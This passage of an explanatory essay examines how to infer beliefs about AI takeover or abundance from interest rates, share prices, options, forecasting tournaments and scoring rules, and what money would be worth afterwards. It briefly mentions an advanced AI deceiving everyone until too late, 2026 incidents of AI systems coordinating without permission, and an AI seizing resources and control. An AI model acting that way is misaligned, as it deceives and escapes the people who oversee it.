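Almost all these models were closed, meaning the company keeps the trained model to itself. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 24 closed models and 23 open ones, which anyone can download and run. Three weeks after a release, the thirty-year yield had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 points if the model was closed and risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points if it was open. The difference between the two is statistically much stronger than the rise after open releases, which some robustness tests could not distinguish from the general trend. When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the effect was close to zero.

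Open models tend to be weaker than the best closed ones, and many come from China, but neither fact explained the difference. Whether forecasters had changed their predicted dates for general AI didn't matter either. That conflicts with the 2026 paper, where the forecasts separate the releases that moved yields from those that didn't, though the samples differ. Andrews and Farboodi also got similar results after adding Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open.

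If the pattern is real, it is a problem for inferring credences in doom or abundance from yields. Open and closed models use much the same technology, and releases of both kinds led forecasters to revise their dates by similar amounts. Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely, or that more firms will borrow to build on them. Either belief would move interest rates without changing how likely investors think a takeover is.

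### Adding share prices

A single yield cannot distinguish expectations of extinction from expectations of abundance, so an observer might also look at share prices. Extinction would make shares worthless, while abundance might make them very valuable. *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* argues that a company that developed superintelligent AI could earn a large share of world output. Anyone who gives this a 10% chance within ten years should therefore want shares in the leading AI companies. If many investors agreed, those shares would be very expensive.

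Chow and colleagues give several reasons why the link is loose. The companies might not keep the profits, because a government could seize the technology or the companies could honour promises to share the proceeds. In 2023 some leading laboratories, such as OpenAI, were private, so the gains might have gone to firms without a public share price. Higher interest rates also reduce what future profits are worth today, even if those profits grow.

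The last reason matters most here. If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy and we ignore uncertainty, a share costs its yearly dividend divided by (r − g). Suppose impatience is 3%, growth is 2%, and the interest rate then rises by half a percentage point. The table shows the share's price as a multiple of its yearly dividend before and after the rise, depending on why the rate rose.

| Aversion to uneven consumption, γ | Reason the rate rose | Share price before | Share price after |
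|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Extinction risk of 0.5% a year | 50 | 40 |
| 0.5 | Growth of 3% instead of 2% | 50 | 67 |
| 2 | Extinction risk of 0.5% a year | 20 | 18 |
| 2 | Growth of 2.25% instead of 2% | 20 | 19 |

If γ is 0.5, shares rise on news of growth and fall on news of danger, so an observer can identify the cause from interest rates and share prices together. If γ is 2, shares fall in both cases, by nearly the same amount. The observer therefore has to know γ, and economists disagree about whether it is above or below 1. Since γ measures how fast the worth of a dollar falls as people get richer, using share prices raises the same question that w raised for bets.

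The prices of land and raw materials have similar problems. They could soar if AI replaced workers but nothing could replace land, but they also fall when interest rates rise, and extinction would make land and raw materials worthless. Share prices around the releases are no more helpful, because in Andrews and Farboodi's data, neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use, moved much differently around releases than around random dates.

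Comparing the prices of several assets can still rule out particular explanations, as the ratio of the two bond prices did. But we can't infer a credence in takeover from those prices without a model of how investors value money in each state. Even with such a model, the credence would be the market's, in which people with more money count for more, so it would not tell us what Ann thinks.

### Should worried people short the market?

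We might learn more from Ann's own investments. The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, has argued for years that people who fear AI catastrophe should bet against the stock market. The usual way is to short it, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has dropped. Many worried people answer that nobody can short the apocalypse. In his post *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Cowen replied that things would probably get visibly worse before the end, and that a person could profit from the decline and give the money to people in need while there was still time.

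Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) proposes a cheaper method: buying put options that pay only if the market falls a very long way. A put is the right to sell at a fixed price, and the buyer can lose no more than it costs. Cowen is not impressed by worried people who own AI shares, because such shares can be expected to earn normal returns even if the owner is completely wrong about AI. He thinks people's short positions, whether explicit or implicit, show what they really believe.

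An example with invented numbers shows what refusing to buy puts would reveal. A share index stands at 100, and a put, the right to sell it at 60 at any time in the next year, costs 50 cents. In a severe crash the index falls to 30, so the put pays 30 dollars. An ordinary crash of that size has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the put is worth 30 cents on average. Ann thinks there is a 20% chance of takeover within ten years, or about 2% a year.

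| Credence in takeover within ten years | Share of takeovers that a severe crash would precede | Value of the put | Buys at 50 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | 90 cents | Yes |
| 20% | One in four | 45 cents | No |
| 8% | All | 54 cents | Yes |

Someone with less than half of Ann's credence might buy the put while Ann refuses it, because her choice depends on whether she thinks markets would see a takeover coming. The two sides really disagree about this. Cowen reports that at a conference in 2024 many worried people insisted the end would come as a complete surprise, because an advanced AI would deceive everyone until it was too late. Someone who believes this has no reason to buy puts. Cowen finds the belief odd, since it implies that investors would notice nothing beforehand. It seems less odd after the incidents of 2026, in which AI systems coordinated without permission while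 share prices stayed high. But most worried people expect some warning signs, and the challenge is stronger for them.

The other main reply is that AI may make shares rise before anything goes wrong. Slow Boring, a newsletter, replied to Cowen that worried people had mostly given optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares, which made good money, and taking a job at Anthropic, which would have. Some recommended call options on share indexes, which pay only if the market rises very far. Cowen's point about normal returns doesn't apply to these options, because buyers lose their money if the boom doesn't arrive, just as buyers of puts do when they are wrong. But buying calls reveals a belief that AI will be immensely profitable, which a person could hold without fearing a takeover.

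Timing adds to the cost. Ann would have to renew her puts every year until the crash, so if she expected it in the eighth year, she would pay eight times for one payout. Options that cover a decade or two are hard to find.

If Chow and colleagues are right, the more natural trade for Ann is to short long-term bonds. She would gain if other investors came to share her view while money was still useful, whether they expected a good extreme or a bad one. If the thirty-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 4.75%, a bond that makes a single payment after thirty years would lose 44% of its price. So far the trade has lost money around closed releases because yields have fallen, and each fall of a tenth of a point costs the short seller about 3%. If investors did not change their minds before a takeover, Ann would gain nothing from being right, which is also a reason to doubt that people like her could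 correct a bond market that ignored the danger.

### People who plan for the worlds they survive

The extinction term in the formula assumes that people who expect to die spend more now. Some critics of the original forum post doubted that they do. A person who gives extinction a 50% chance may still look after her savings in case she survives, since what she does with them makes no difference otherwise. The same objection applies to Caplan's expectation that sincere pessimists would borrow heavily.

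If every investor behaved like this, the extinction risk δ would drop out of the formula. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and an extinction risk of 3% a year, the interest rate would stay at 3% instead of rising to 6%, and an observer would conclude that investors saw no danger.

The comparison with cards is inexact because a losing player gets nothing from the cards played before the loss, while money spent before an extinction still buys a holiday or a year off work. A person who mainly wants to enjoy her money should therefore spend somewhat more as the risk grows, even if she also prepares to survive. The card player's rule suits someone who cares mainly about what happens beyond her own life, such as providing for her children or supporting a cause that matters only if humanity continues. Many of the people most worried about AI are like this.

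Chow and colleagues review studies of how people respond to the risk of their own death, and these mostly support the formula. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people expected the world to go on after they died, and there is much less evidence about threats to everyone. In a comparison of 19 developed countries in the 1980s, national saving tended to be lower where people thought nuclear war more likely, a correlation that Chow and colleagues call only suggestive.

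## The case for asking without money at stake

A researcher who wants to know what Ann thinks about takeover can also just ask her. The statistician Morris DeGroot built a theory of probability on this approach in *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970). His theory starts from a person's judgement that one event is at least as likely as another, which Savage had derived from choices between bets.

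### Comparing takeover with a spinner

To ask DeGroot's question, a researcher describes a pointer that stops at random on a dial numbered from 0 to 100. The researcher asks Ann whether takeover is more or less likely than the pointer stopping below 50, and she says less likely. She thinks takeover is more likely than the pointer stopping below 10, and at 20 she can't choose between them, so her credence is 20%. The matching-probability method asks almost the same question but attaches a prize to whichever event she picks. She would then settle at 2.4, because money would be worth less to her after takeover. DeGroot's question has no prize, so the worth of money after takeover can't affect her answer.

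DeGroot proved that judgements about which of two events is more likely determine a unique probability for every event if they meet a few conditions. For example, if Ann thinks abundance is more likely than takeover, she must also think that "abundance or neither" is more likely than "takeover or neither". A researcher can check whether she does. The rescaling argument does not apply, because these judgements involve no utility to divide by the multipliers. The method even works for extinction, where every bet fails.

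But Ann could pass all the checks and still be insincere or careless. Answers about rare events also depend heavily on how a researcher asks. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed American college graduates about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered in per cent, and about 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds after seeing the odds of some rare events. Neither group had money at stake, and at least one of the medians must be far from what people would say after careful thought.

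Payment could give people a reason to answer carefully, as long as it doesn't depend on whether takeover happens. Some methods pay people within days or weeks by comparing their answers with other people's. Ann collects the money in the ordinary world whether or not takeover comes later, so w doesn't affect her decision, even if it is zero.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec, an economist and psychologist, published the best known of these methods in 2004 and called it the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

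ln (actual share who gave the answer / typical predicted share)

where the typical prediction is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer earns a positive score when it is more common than people predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions, using a proper scoring rule.

Suppose a panel is asked whether the chance of takeover is above 10%. Ann's honest answer is yes and Ben's is no. Everyone initially thinks the panel is equally likely to be a worried one, in which 60% would say yes, or a calm one, in which 20% would. Ann's own opinion is evidence about the panel, so she now thinks there is a 75% chance that it is worried, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and predicts that half will say yes. Ben thinks there is a one in three chance that the panel is worried and predicts that a third will say yes.

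| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| If the panel is worried | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| If the panel is calm | −0.59 | +0.24 |
| Ann's expected score | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Ben's expected score | −0.28 | +0.05 |

Each respondent does best by answering honestly. People who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others expect, so they think their own answer will turn out to be more common than predicted.

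This works only if people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. If Ann already knew how the panel would answer, she would learn nothing new from her own opinion, and the score would give her no reason to be honest. That could easily happen with AI risk, because many experts have published their estimates.

In a study of more than 2,000 academic psychologists published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tested the method by promising some participants that truthful answers would bring a larger donation to charity. Of these, 1.7% admitted to having falsified data, compared with 0.6% of those who received no such promise. The promise seems to have made people more honest about something embarrassing, although most of them probably took the researchers' word for it rather than working through the formula. Lehmann (2024), reviewing methods that can be used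 without knowing the true answer, suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler rule in *Reciprocal Scoring*. An organiser divides good forecasters into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Suppose the payment is 100 × [1 − (r − m)²] dollars, where r is Ann's report and m is the other team's median. If she expects that median to be 20%, she expects to earn 100 dollars by reporting 20% and 99 by reporting 10%.

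Ann does best by reporting honestly if she expects careful people on the other team to reach the same conclusion she did. Karger and colleagues model each forecaster as getting an independent, unbiased reading of the truth. Ann has no reason to think the others' readings are higher or lower than hers, so her own reading is her best guess about theirs.

People could also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too to match her answer. A forecaster might also ignore information that she thinks the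 other team lacks. The remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is about 0.5%.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online in June 2021 to forecast ten things for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first could win a $100 prize for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, the second for forecasts close to those of a panel of "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments), and the third only by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters also took part. Error is in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and a lower number means a better forecast.

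| Group | People | Median error | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery only | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |
| Superforecasters, scored against outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | 135 |

Scoring people against other forecasters improved their accuracy as much as scoring them against the outcomes did. It did slightly worse on a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates. Results from the lottery group also suggest that people are less accurate when accuracy isn't rewarded, though the loss is small compared with the differences between people.

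These results don't show whether the method would work for questions about AI takeover. Many people believe that superforecasters are badly wrong about AI, though hardly anyone believes this about next month's weather. If Ann believes the probability is 20% but expects the other team to settle on 5%, she expects to earn $97.75 by reporting 20% and $100 by reporting 5%. Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster who knows the others have strong records has no reason to expect them to be biased. This is convincing for questions like those on which the others built their records, but nobody has a record on AI takeovers.

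### Markets that settle themselves

A prediction exchange can also avoid waiting for the event by paying traders according to the market's own closing price. The danger is that traders will try to predict that price and ignore the question. *Self Resolving Prediction Markets*, a LessWrong post, adds that a manipulator could push the price anywhere, because other traders would have no reliable reward for pushing it back.

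Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-Resolving Information Markets*, ran a ten-round test with six people. In each round, three people traded in an ordinary market and three in a self-resolving one, and everyone estimated the share of black balls in a virtual urn after seeing five random draws. The markets closed at a random moment so nobody could fix the price at the end. The average squared error was 0.033 in the ordinary markets and 0.012 in the self-resolving ones. Most of the gap comes from one round in which the ordinary market closed at 72% and the true share was 28%. Without that round, the averages are 0.014 and 0.013.

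The traders therefore seem to have taken the question at face value even when the truth could not affect their pay. One said it wasn't clear what else they could do. But ten rounds are too few for a statistical comparison, as Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge. The instructions to traders also described the price as a judgement based on the draws. And the traders had no opinions about the urn beforehand, whereas traders in a market on takeover could coordinate on a well-known published estimate instead.

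Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a version that makes honesty the best policy under stated assumptions. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and add their own. After each report there is a small chance that the market ends. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else is scored against the final report. If the previous report was b, Ann reports r and the final report is f, her score is

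f × ln (r / b) + (1 − f) × ln [(1 − r) / (1 − b)]

Suppose the previous report was 10%, Ann reports 20%, and each point is worth $100. She gains $8.50 if the final report is 25% and loses $7.72 if it is 5%. If everyone repeats the same number, only the first forecaster can earn anything, so forecasters have little reason to collude that way.

The final forecaster will know what Ann's report revealed and much more. Ann can't predict whether the extra evidence will raise or lower the final report, so on average she expects it to equal her own credence of 20%. She then expects to gain $4.44 by reporting 20%, $1.87 by reporting 30% and nothing by repeating 10%. She might still exaggerate to pull the final report further her way, but the forecasters between her and the end prevent this because their evidence outweighs her influence. An organiser who wants to score 40 forecasters on average and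 pay the last ten a flat fee would give the market a 2% chance of ending after each report.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, that their evidence is independent given the truth, and that they started from the same beliefs. People who disagree about takeover probably did not start from the same beliefs, since they have mostly read the same arguments and find them convincing to different degrees. Suppose Cara's credence is 50%, the previous report was 10%, and she thinks the final forecaster will report 10% whatever she does. She expects to lose 37 dollars by reporting 50% and nothing by repeating 10%. If she repeats 10%, the market will reflect what people expect the majority to say and leave out her own opinion. Srinivasan and colleagues consider testing their design the most important next step.

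Even honest reports may not combine into a good group estimate. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely possibilities, the first of which is the hypothesis. One expert has privately ruled out the second possibility and another has ruled out the third, so together they could prove the hypothesis. Each reports 50%. When they see each other's reports, they must guess whether they ruled out the same possibility. They stay at 50% if they think their evidence is the same, go to 100% if they think it is different, and end at 69% if they consider every degree of overlap equally likely.

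Osipov and Osipov propose adding a chat to a self-resolving market in play money, so that traders can explain their reasons. They cite an experiment where traders tried to work out the order in which three genes activate each other. When each trader had private clues, the market failed to combine them in half the cases, but when the clues were public, its price was right every time. A chat might also help with questions about takeover, where a reader could learn more from the arguments than from the final number. It would not make Cara and Ben agree if they weigh the same arguments differently.

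### What forecasters said about AI catastrophe

Ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because the answers come too late to score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) therefore recommends also measuring how well people predict each other's judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI or other dangers. Participants estimated the risks alone, then discussed them in teams, and could earn rewards for good forecasts, explanations and persuasive arguments. The institute also asked them to predict each other's answers.

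| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. Paying people only for matching the other group's forecasts would have hidden this gap, since an AI expert who knew the superforecasters' views would have earned the most by reporting a probability near 0.38%. The questions also leave out any takeover in which AI kills less than a tenth of humanity.

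The institute then studied the disagreement with 22 people. In its 2024 report, the "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "sceptical" group put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much after weeks of reading and debate. The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap, so a bet on a linked event would have given little evidence of who was right. When asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and very low well-being, the groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%, so much of their disagreement was about timing.

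These figures come from a tournament that ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and its participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but an AI did win gold by then. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on such short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The forecasting errors are a good reason to ask everyone again, but they do not show that the more worried group was right about extinction.

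### Points and reputation after takeover

People who answer without money at stake may still want credit for being right, and credit, like the points on Metaculus, may lose its value after a takeover. Ann's 20% may look alarmist if no takeover happens, and if one does, few people may be left who care what she predicted. So if she cares only about how her forecast will look once everyone knows the outcome, she will report less than she believes.

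The effect can be large even when credit for a correct forecast keeps much of its value. An expert who reports a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe, but would care half as much about having been right after a catastrophe, may believe the chance is 21%.

The tournament gives some evidence that forecasters are not thinking only of later credit. Nobody can receive credit after extinction, so a forecaster who cared only about later credit would report a zero probability of extinction, but the median AI expert reported 3%. Most participants apparently wanted to give an honest answer or to impress people who would read it soon.

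Reputation among living colleagues matters as much as usual, but it can distort answers in other ways. One research group may find an estimate of 50% hysterical, while another finds 0.1% complacent. Some people also hope that a high figure will persuade governments to act, or fear that it will bring regulation, and a few dollars from a truth serum would hardly outweigh those motives. Collecting answers anonymously removes the concern for reputation, but a campaigner could still exaggerate to move the published median. A researcher can check for this by comparing Ann's stated 20% with what she would pay for a takeover contract. If she would pay 2.4 cents, the two answers are consistent only if a dollar after a takeover would be worth about a tenth as much to her as a dollar without one. The researcher can then ask her whether she believes that.

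## What money would be worth after takeover or abundance

When a researcher asks Ann whether a dollar would really be worth a tenth as much to her after a takeover, she needs some way to work out the answer. Economists usually start from what a person would be able to consume. Suppose Ann would consume c times as much after the event as she would without it, and let γ again be her aversion to uneven consumption. Then, for a prize that keeps up with inflation,

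w = 1 / c^γ

If she consumed ten times as much, w would be 0.1 with a γ of 1 and 0.01 with a γ of 2. For a worker whose income halved, w would be 2 or 4 for the same two values of γ. The table also gives the credence that would fit Ann's price of 2.4 cents in each case.

| Consumption, compared with the ordinary world | w if γ is 1 | Credence that fits 2.4 cents | w if γ is 2 | Credence that fits 2.4 cents |
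|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times as much | 0.02 | 56% | 0.0004 | 98% |
| 10 times as much | 0.1 | 20% | 0.01 | 71% |
| Twice as much | 0.5 | 4.8% | 0.25 | 9.1% |
| The same | 1 | 2.4% | 1 | 2.4% |
| Half as much | 2 | 1.2% | 4 | 0.6% |

Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell (2008), in *The marginal utility of income*, estimated γ at about 1.26 from surveys of happiness and income in many countries. With that figure, a tenfold rise in consumption gives a w of 0.055. But the surveys compare people living today, and nobody knows whether the same curve holds for someone fifty times richer than she used to be.

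The value of money also depends on how the abundance arrives. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, has said that AI will "make almost everything cost less", according to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. Suppose all prices fell to a tenth while Ann's income in dollars stayed the same. She would consume ten times as much, but an ordinary dollar would also buy ten times as much. With a γ of 1 the two effects cancel and w is 1. With a γ of 2, w is 0.1. A prize adjusted for inflation would shrink to 10 cents on the dollar, so its w would be 0.1 with a γ of 1 and 0.01 with a γ of 2. Most of the private bets about AI adjust for inflation, so they would pay least in this kind of abundance.

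### What a takeover would leave

If takeover means extinction, w is zero and there is nothing to argue about. The disagreement is about survivors.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) give several reasons to expect that people would lose control of resources. An AI with almost any open-ended goal would have reason to acquire them, and a conflict over energy and raw materials could leave it in control of both. Because software is easy to copy, one AI might come to dominate even if several advanced AIs appeared at once. Growiec and Prettner also expect a takeover to be irreversible. People honour claims such as bank deposits and winning bets because courts and police enforce them. After such a takeover, these claims would be worth something only if the AI chose to respect them.

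Prices might disappear if a single AI planned the whole economy. If several AIs or groups of people still traded, they would probably need something like money, since even enormous resources are finite. But a human who had won a bet might still be unable to collect any of it.

Some takeovers would be good for people, though. In Growiec and Prettner's best case, which they call cornucopia, an AI whose goal is human flourishing is in control and makes people very rich. They also allow for cases in which humanity dies out only some time after the takeover, so survivors might have years to spend their winnings. Ann therefore has to average over several kinds of takeover. Here is one set of invented answers, with a γ of 1.

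| Kind of takeover | Share of Ann's credence in takeover | w | Share × w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| People survive but lose their property | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| A kind AI makes everyone ten times richer | 15% | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Money still works, and Ann's income halves | 5% | 2 | 0.100 |
| All takeovers | 100% | | 0.115 |

She thinks money would be useless in four takeovers out of five, yet her w is slightly above 0.1. Nearly all of it comes from the one takeover in twenty that would leave her poor in a world that still used money. If she moved another 5% from "lose their property" to that case, w would rise to 0.215 and her price for the contract would rise from 2.8 cents to 5.1, even though her probability of takeover would not change. Arguing that w is about zero because money will be worthless after takeover is therefore riskier than it looks, since an unlikely exception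 can account for most of w.

### When everyone is rich

Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* quotes Elon Musk as saying that if predictions about AI come true, "saving for retirement will be irrelevant". One participant in *We need a standard set of community advice*, a 2021 online discussion about preparing financially for AGI, called money after AGI "practically worthless". The participant expected that people would either be dead or receive equal consideration regardless of what shares they owned, and that donations would do little good compared with what the same money could have done earlier.

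Others in the discussion disagreed. One said that people will always value services provided by other people, and that these will stay scarce. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of concerts, where having human performers is part of what people want, however well a robot plays. This is a good argument that money would still have uses, but a weaker one that w would be near 1. If everybody were ten times richer and the number of concerts stayed the same, people would bid ticket prices up about tenfold, and a fixed prize would buy about a tenth as many tickets.

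A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks new products have historically slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar as people get richer, but haven't reversed it. If that continued, it would be a reason to use a lower γ for abundance, but still above zero.

Another reply in the 2021 discussion concerned people who would give their winnings away. Someone who wants as many happy beings as possible to exist, and who owns a tiny part of the world's wealth, can keep buying happiness at roughly the same rate however rich the world gets, so her w stays close to 1. If she cares instead about the fraction of all beings who are happy, her share of world wealth matters. If the world becomes fifty times richer, a fixed prize is a fiftieth of the share it used to be, so her w is 0.02. Two donors who think abundance equally likely could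 therefore offer very different prices for the same contract because their ethical views differ.

Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for everyone should accept in return for faster growth, and their results depend on a related assumption. A planner who cannot eliminate the risk may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. That result can fail only if there is no ceiling on how much consumption can improve life, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. A γ above 1 implies such a ceiling. With a γ of 2, a tenfold rise in consumption takes a person nine-tenths of the way from her present utility to the maximum. Someone with these preferences should care very little about a prize paid in a world of abundance.

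### Who would own the machines

These arguments assume that a person gets rich along with the economy. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that many people would not. Until now, extra capital has been of little use without extra workers, so when the rich accumulated capital, they pushed down its return and pushed up wages. Once machines can do all the work, this would stop. Nearly all income would then go to whoever owns the machines, and without heavy taxes on capital, that would depend on who was wealthy when the change came.

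Trammell measures the effect with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth. About half of the poorer half's wealth is real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house does not help make chips or robots. After full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

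An invented economy shows how this affects w. Owners of capital receive a third of all income today. Full automation multiplies total income by ten and gives all of it to them, so each dollar of capital income becomes 30 dollars if today's owners keep their shares. Four people each live on 60,000 dollars a year, and their savings earn 5%.

| Savings today | Income after automation | w if γ is 1 | w if γ is 2 |
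|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 dollars | 600,000 dollars | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 40,000 dollars | 60,000 dollars | 1 | 1 |
| 20,000 dollars | 30,000 dollars | 2 | 4 |
| None | Nothing, without redistribution | Extremely high | Extremely high |

All four have the same income now and expect the same future, but their betting prices would still differ enormously. The last row is the most uncertain. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with little savings could be unable to support themselves, and compare proposals for sharing the gains. If a government paid everyone a generous income, the last row would look like the first. Wages need not vanish either. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that wages could rise or fall under full automation, because workers would get a rapidly shrinking share of rapidly growing output.

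Someone who is unsure which row she will be in needs to average w across the rows, weighted by their probabilities, rather than calculate it from her average consumption. Suppose she thinks abundance has a 90% chance of making her ten times richer and a 10% chance of halving her income. Her average w is 0.29 if γ is 1 and 0.41 if γ is 2, and most of it comes from the small chance of being left behind. Calculating w from her average consumption, which is about nine times today's, would give only 0.11 and 0.012. A higher γ therefore raises w in this example instead of lowering it.

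### Money that arrives in time

The argument about ownership concerns what people own before the change. In the invented economy, a dollar invested before automation earns 1.50 a year afterwards instead of 5 cents. The person with 40,000 in savings has the same income in both worlds, so she should value that early dollar 30 times as much if automation is coming. The person with 400,000 should value it three times as much if γ is 1 and 0.3 times as much if γ is 2. Neither of them can invest early with money from a contract that pays after automation. So a person may reasonably have a w far below 1 for a bet on abundance itself and far above 1 for a bet that settles a year or two earlier.

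Some people doubt that ordinary savings would matter. In the LessWrong discussion of *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, one participant thought it highly unlikely that having $300,000 invested instead of $100,000 would measurably change the share of resources beyond the solar system that the average person's descendants could control. That may be right about the distant future, but it doesn't address how a worker would pay the rent.

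People who hope to prevent a catastrophe have a different reason to want money early. The participant who called money practically worthless after AGI still thought it might be worth getting rich beforehand, to pay for last-ditch work on safety. Suppose such a person thinks a dramatic warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and that a dollar in the months after it would be worth five times as much to the cause as usual. She would pay up to 56 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the sign appears. An observer who read that price as her probability would think her credence was nearly three times what it is.

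### Two models by the same economist

Caleb Maresca has built two models of how people would save if they expected AI to take over most work, and the models predict opposite changes in interest rates.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models identical households with a γ of 1. On some uncertain date, AI replaces all human labour, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. Workers' former wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its capital relative to everyone else's, raised to the power λ. A household with 10% more capital than the others gets 10% more AI labour if λ is 1, and 46% more if λ is 4. If λ is 0, wealth doesn't affect a household's share, and the model is the same as Chow and colleagues' without extinction.

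Only capital counts in this race, so a household that lends its money falls behind and wants a high interest rate to compensate. The table gives first-year interest rates for two sets of beliefs about when AI will arrive. One is based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on Metaculus, whose forecasters expected it sooner.

| How strongly wealth affects later shares | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
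|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| λ = 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| λ = 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

At first the households save about 80% of what the economy produces. Because they all do this, none gets ahead. Maresca compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Maresca concedes that an 80% savings rate is extreme and that real households would respond less.

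In this model, people are willing to lend when a dollar today is worth 0.99 × (1 + r) times what they expect a dollar to be worth next year. At an interest rate of 16.34%, they expect a dollar to be worth 13% less next year. This is partly because AI may make them rich, but mostly because they are living on a fifth of their income to buy capital, so an extra dollar to spend is very valuable to them now. With λ at 0, the same beliefs about AI imply a fall of only 2%.

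In the second model, from 2026, households differ from each other, and the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth speeds up to 11%. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution quotes, the equity premium, the extra return people expect from shares over safe assets, widens from 6% to over 20%. In a passage Blockworks quotes, people who live on their wages and can't buy risky assets "increase their savings in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". Their demand for safe assets pushes the return on those assets to near zero. If these people are as patient as the households in the 2025 model, a rate of zero means they expect a dollar to be worth about 1% more next year, in an economy growing at 11%.

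Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". The difference that matters for estimating w is who can buy a share in the machines. If everybody can, they race to do so, while people who can't are afraid of ending up in the bottom rows of the savings table. The second model also predicts only a small effect on long-term yields. This fits the modest falls in yields around the release of new AI models somewhat better than the first model's prediction does, but many other explanations fit those falls too.

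### What people do with their own savings

If workers feared what Maresca's second model describes, they should be saving more. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (2026) uses a national survey of about 1,300 heads of household, which questioned those who had jobs in December 2024 and again in December 2025. Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, after allowing for income, age and other differences. Overall, the share of workers expecting to save less rose from 11% to 21%.

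This is weak evidence against a race to save. The survey counted investments separately from saving, so a worker moving money from a savings account into shares could truthfully say she would save less. Many of the worried workers may also have been short of money already. Among all those who could afford less in 2025 than in 2024, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of the rest. Losing a job to AI is also very different from living in a world where nobody has one.

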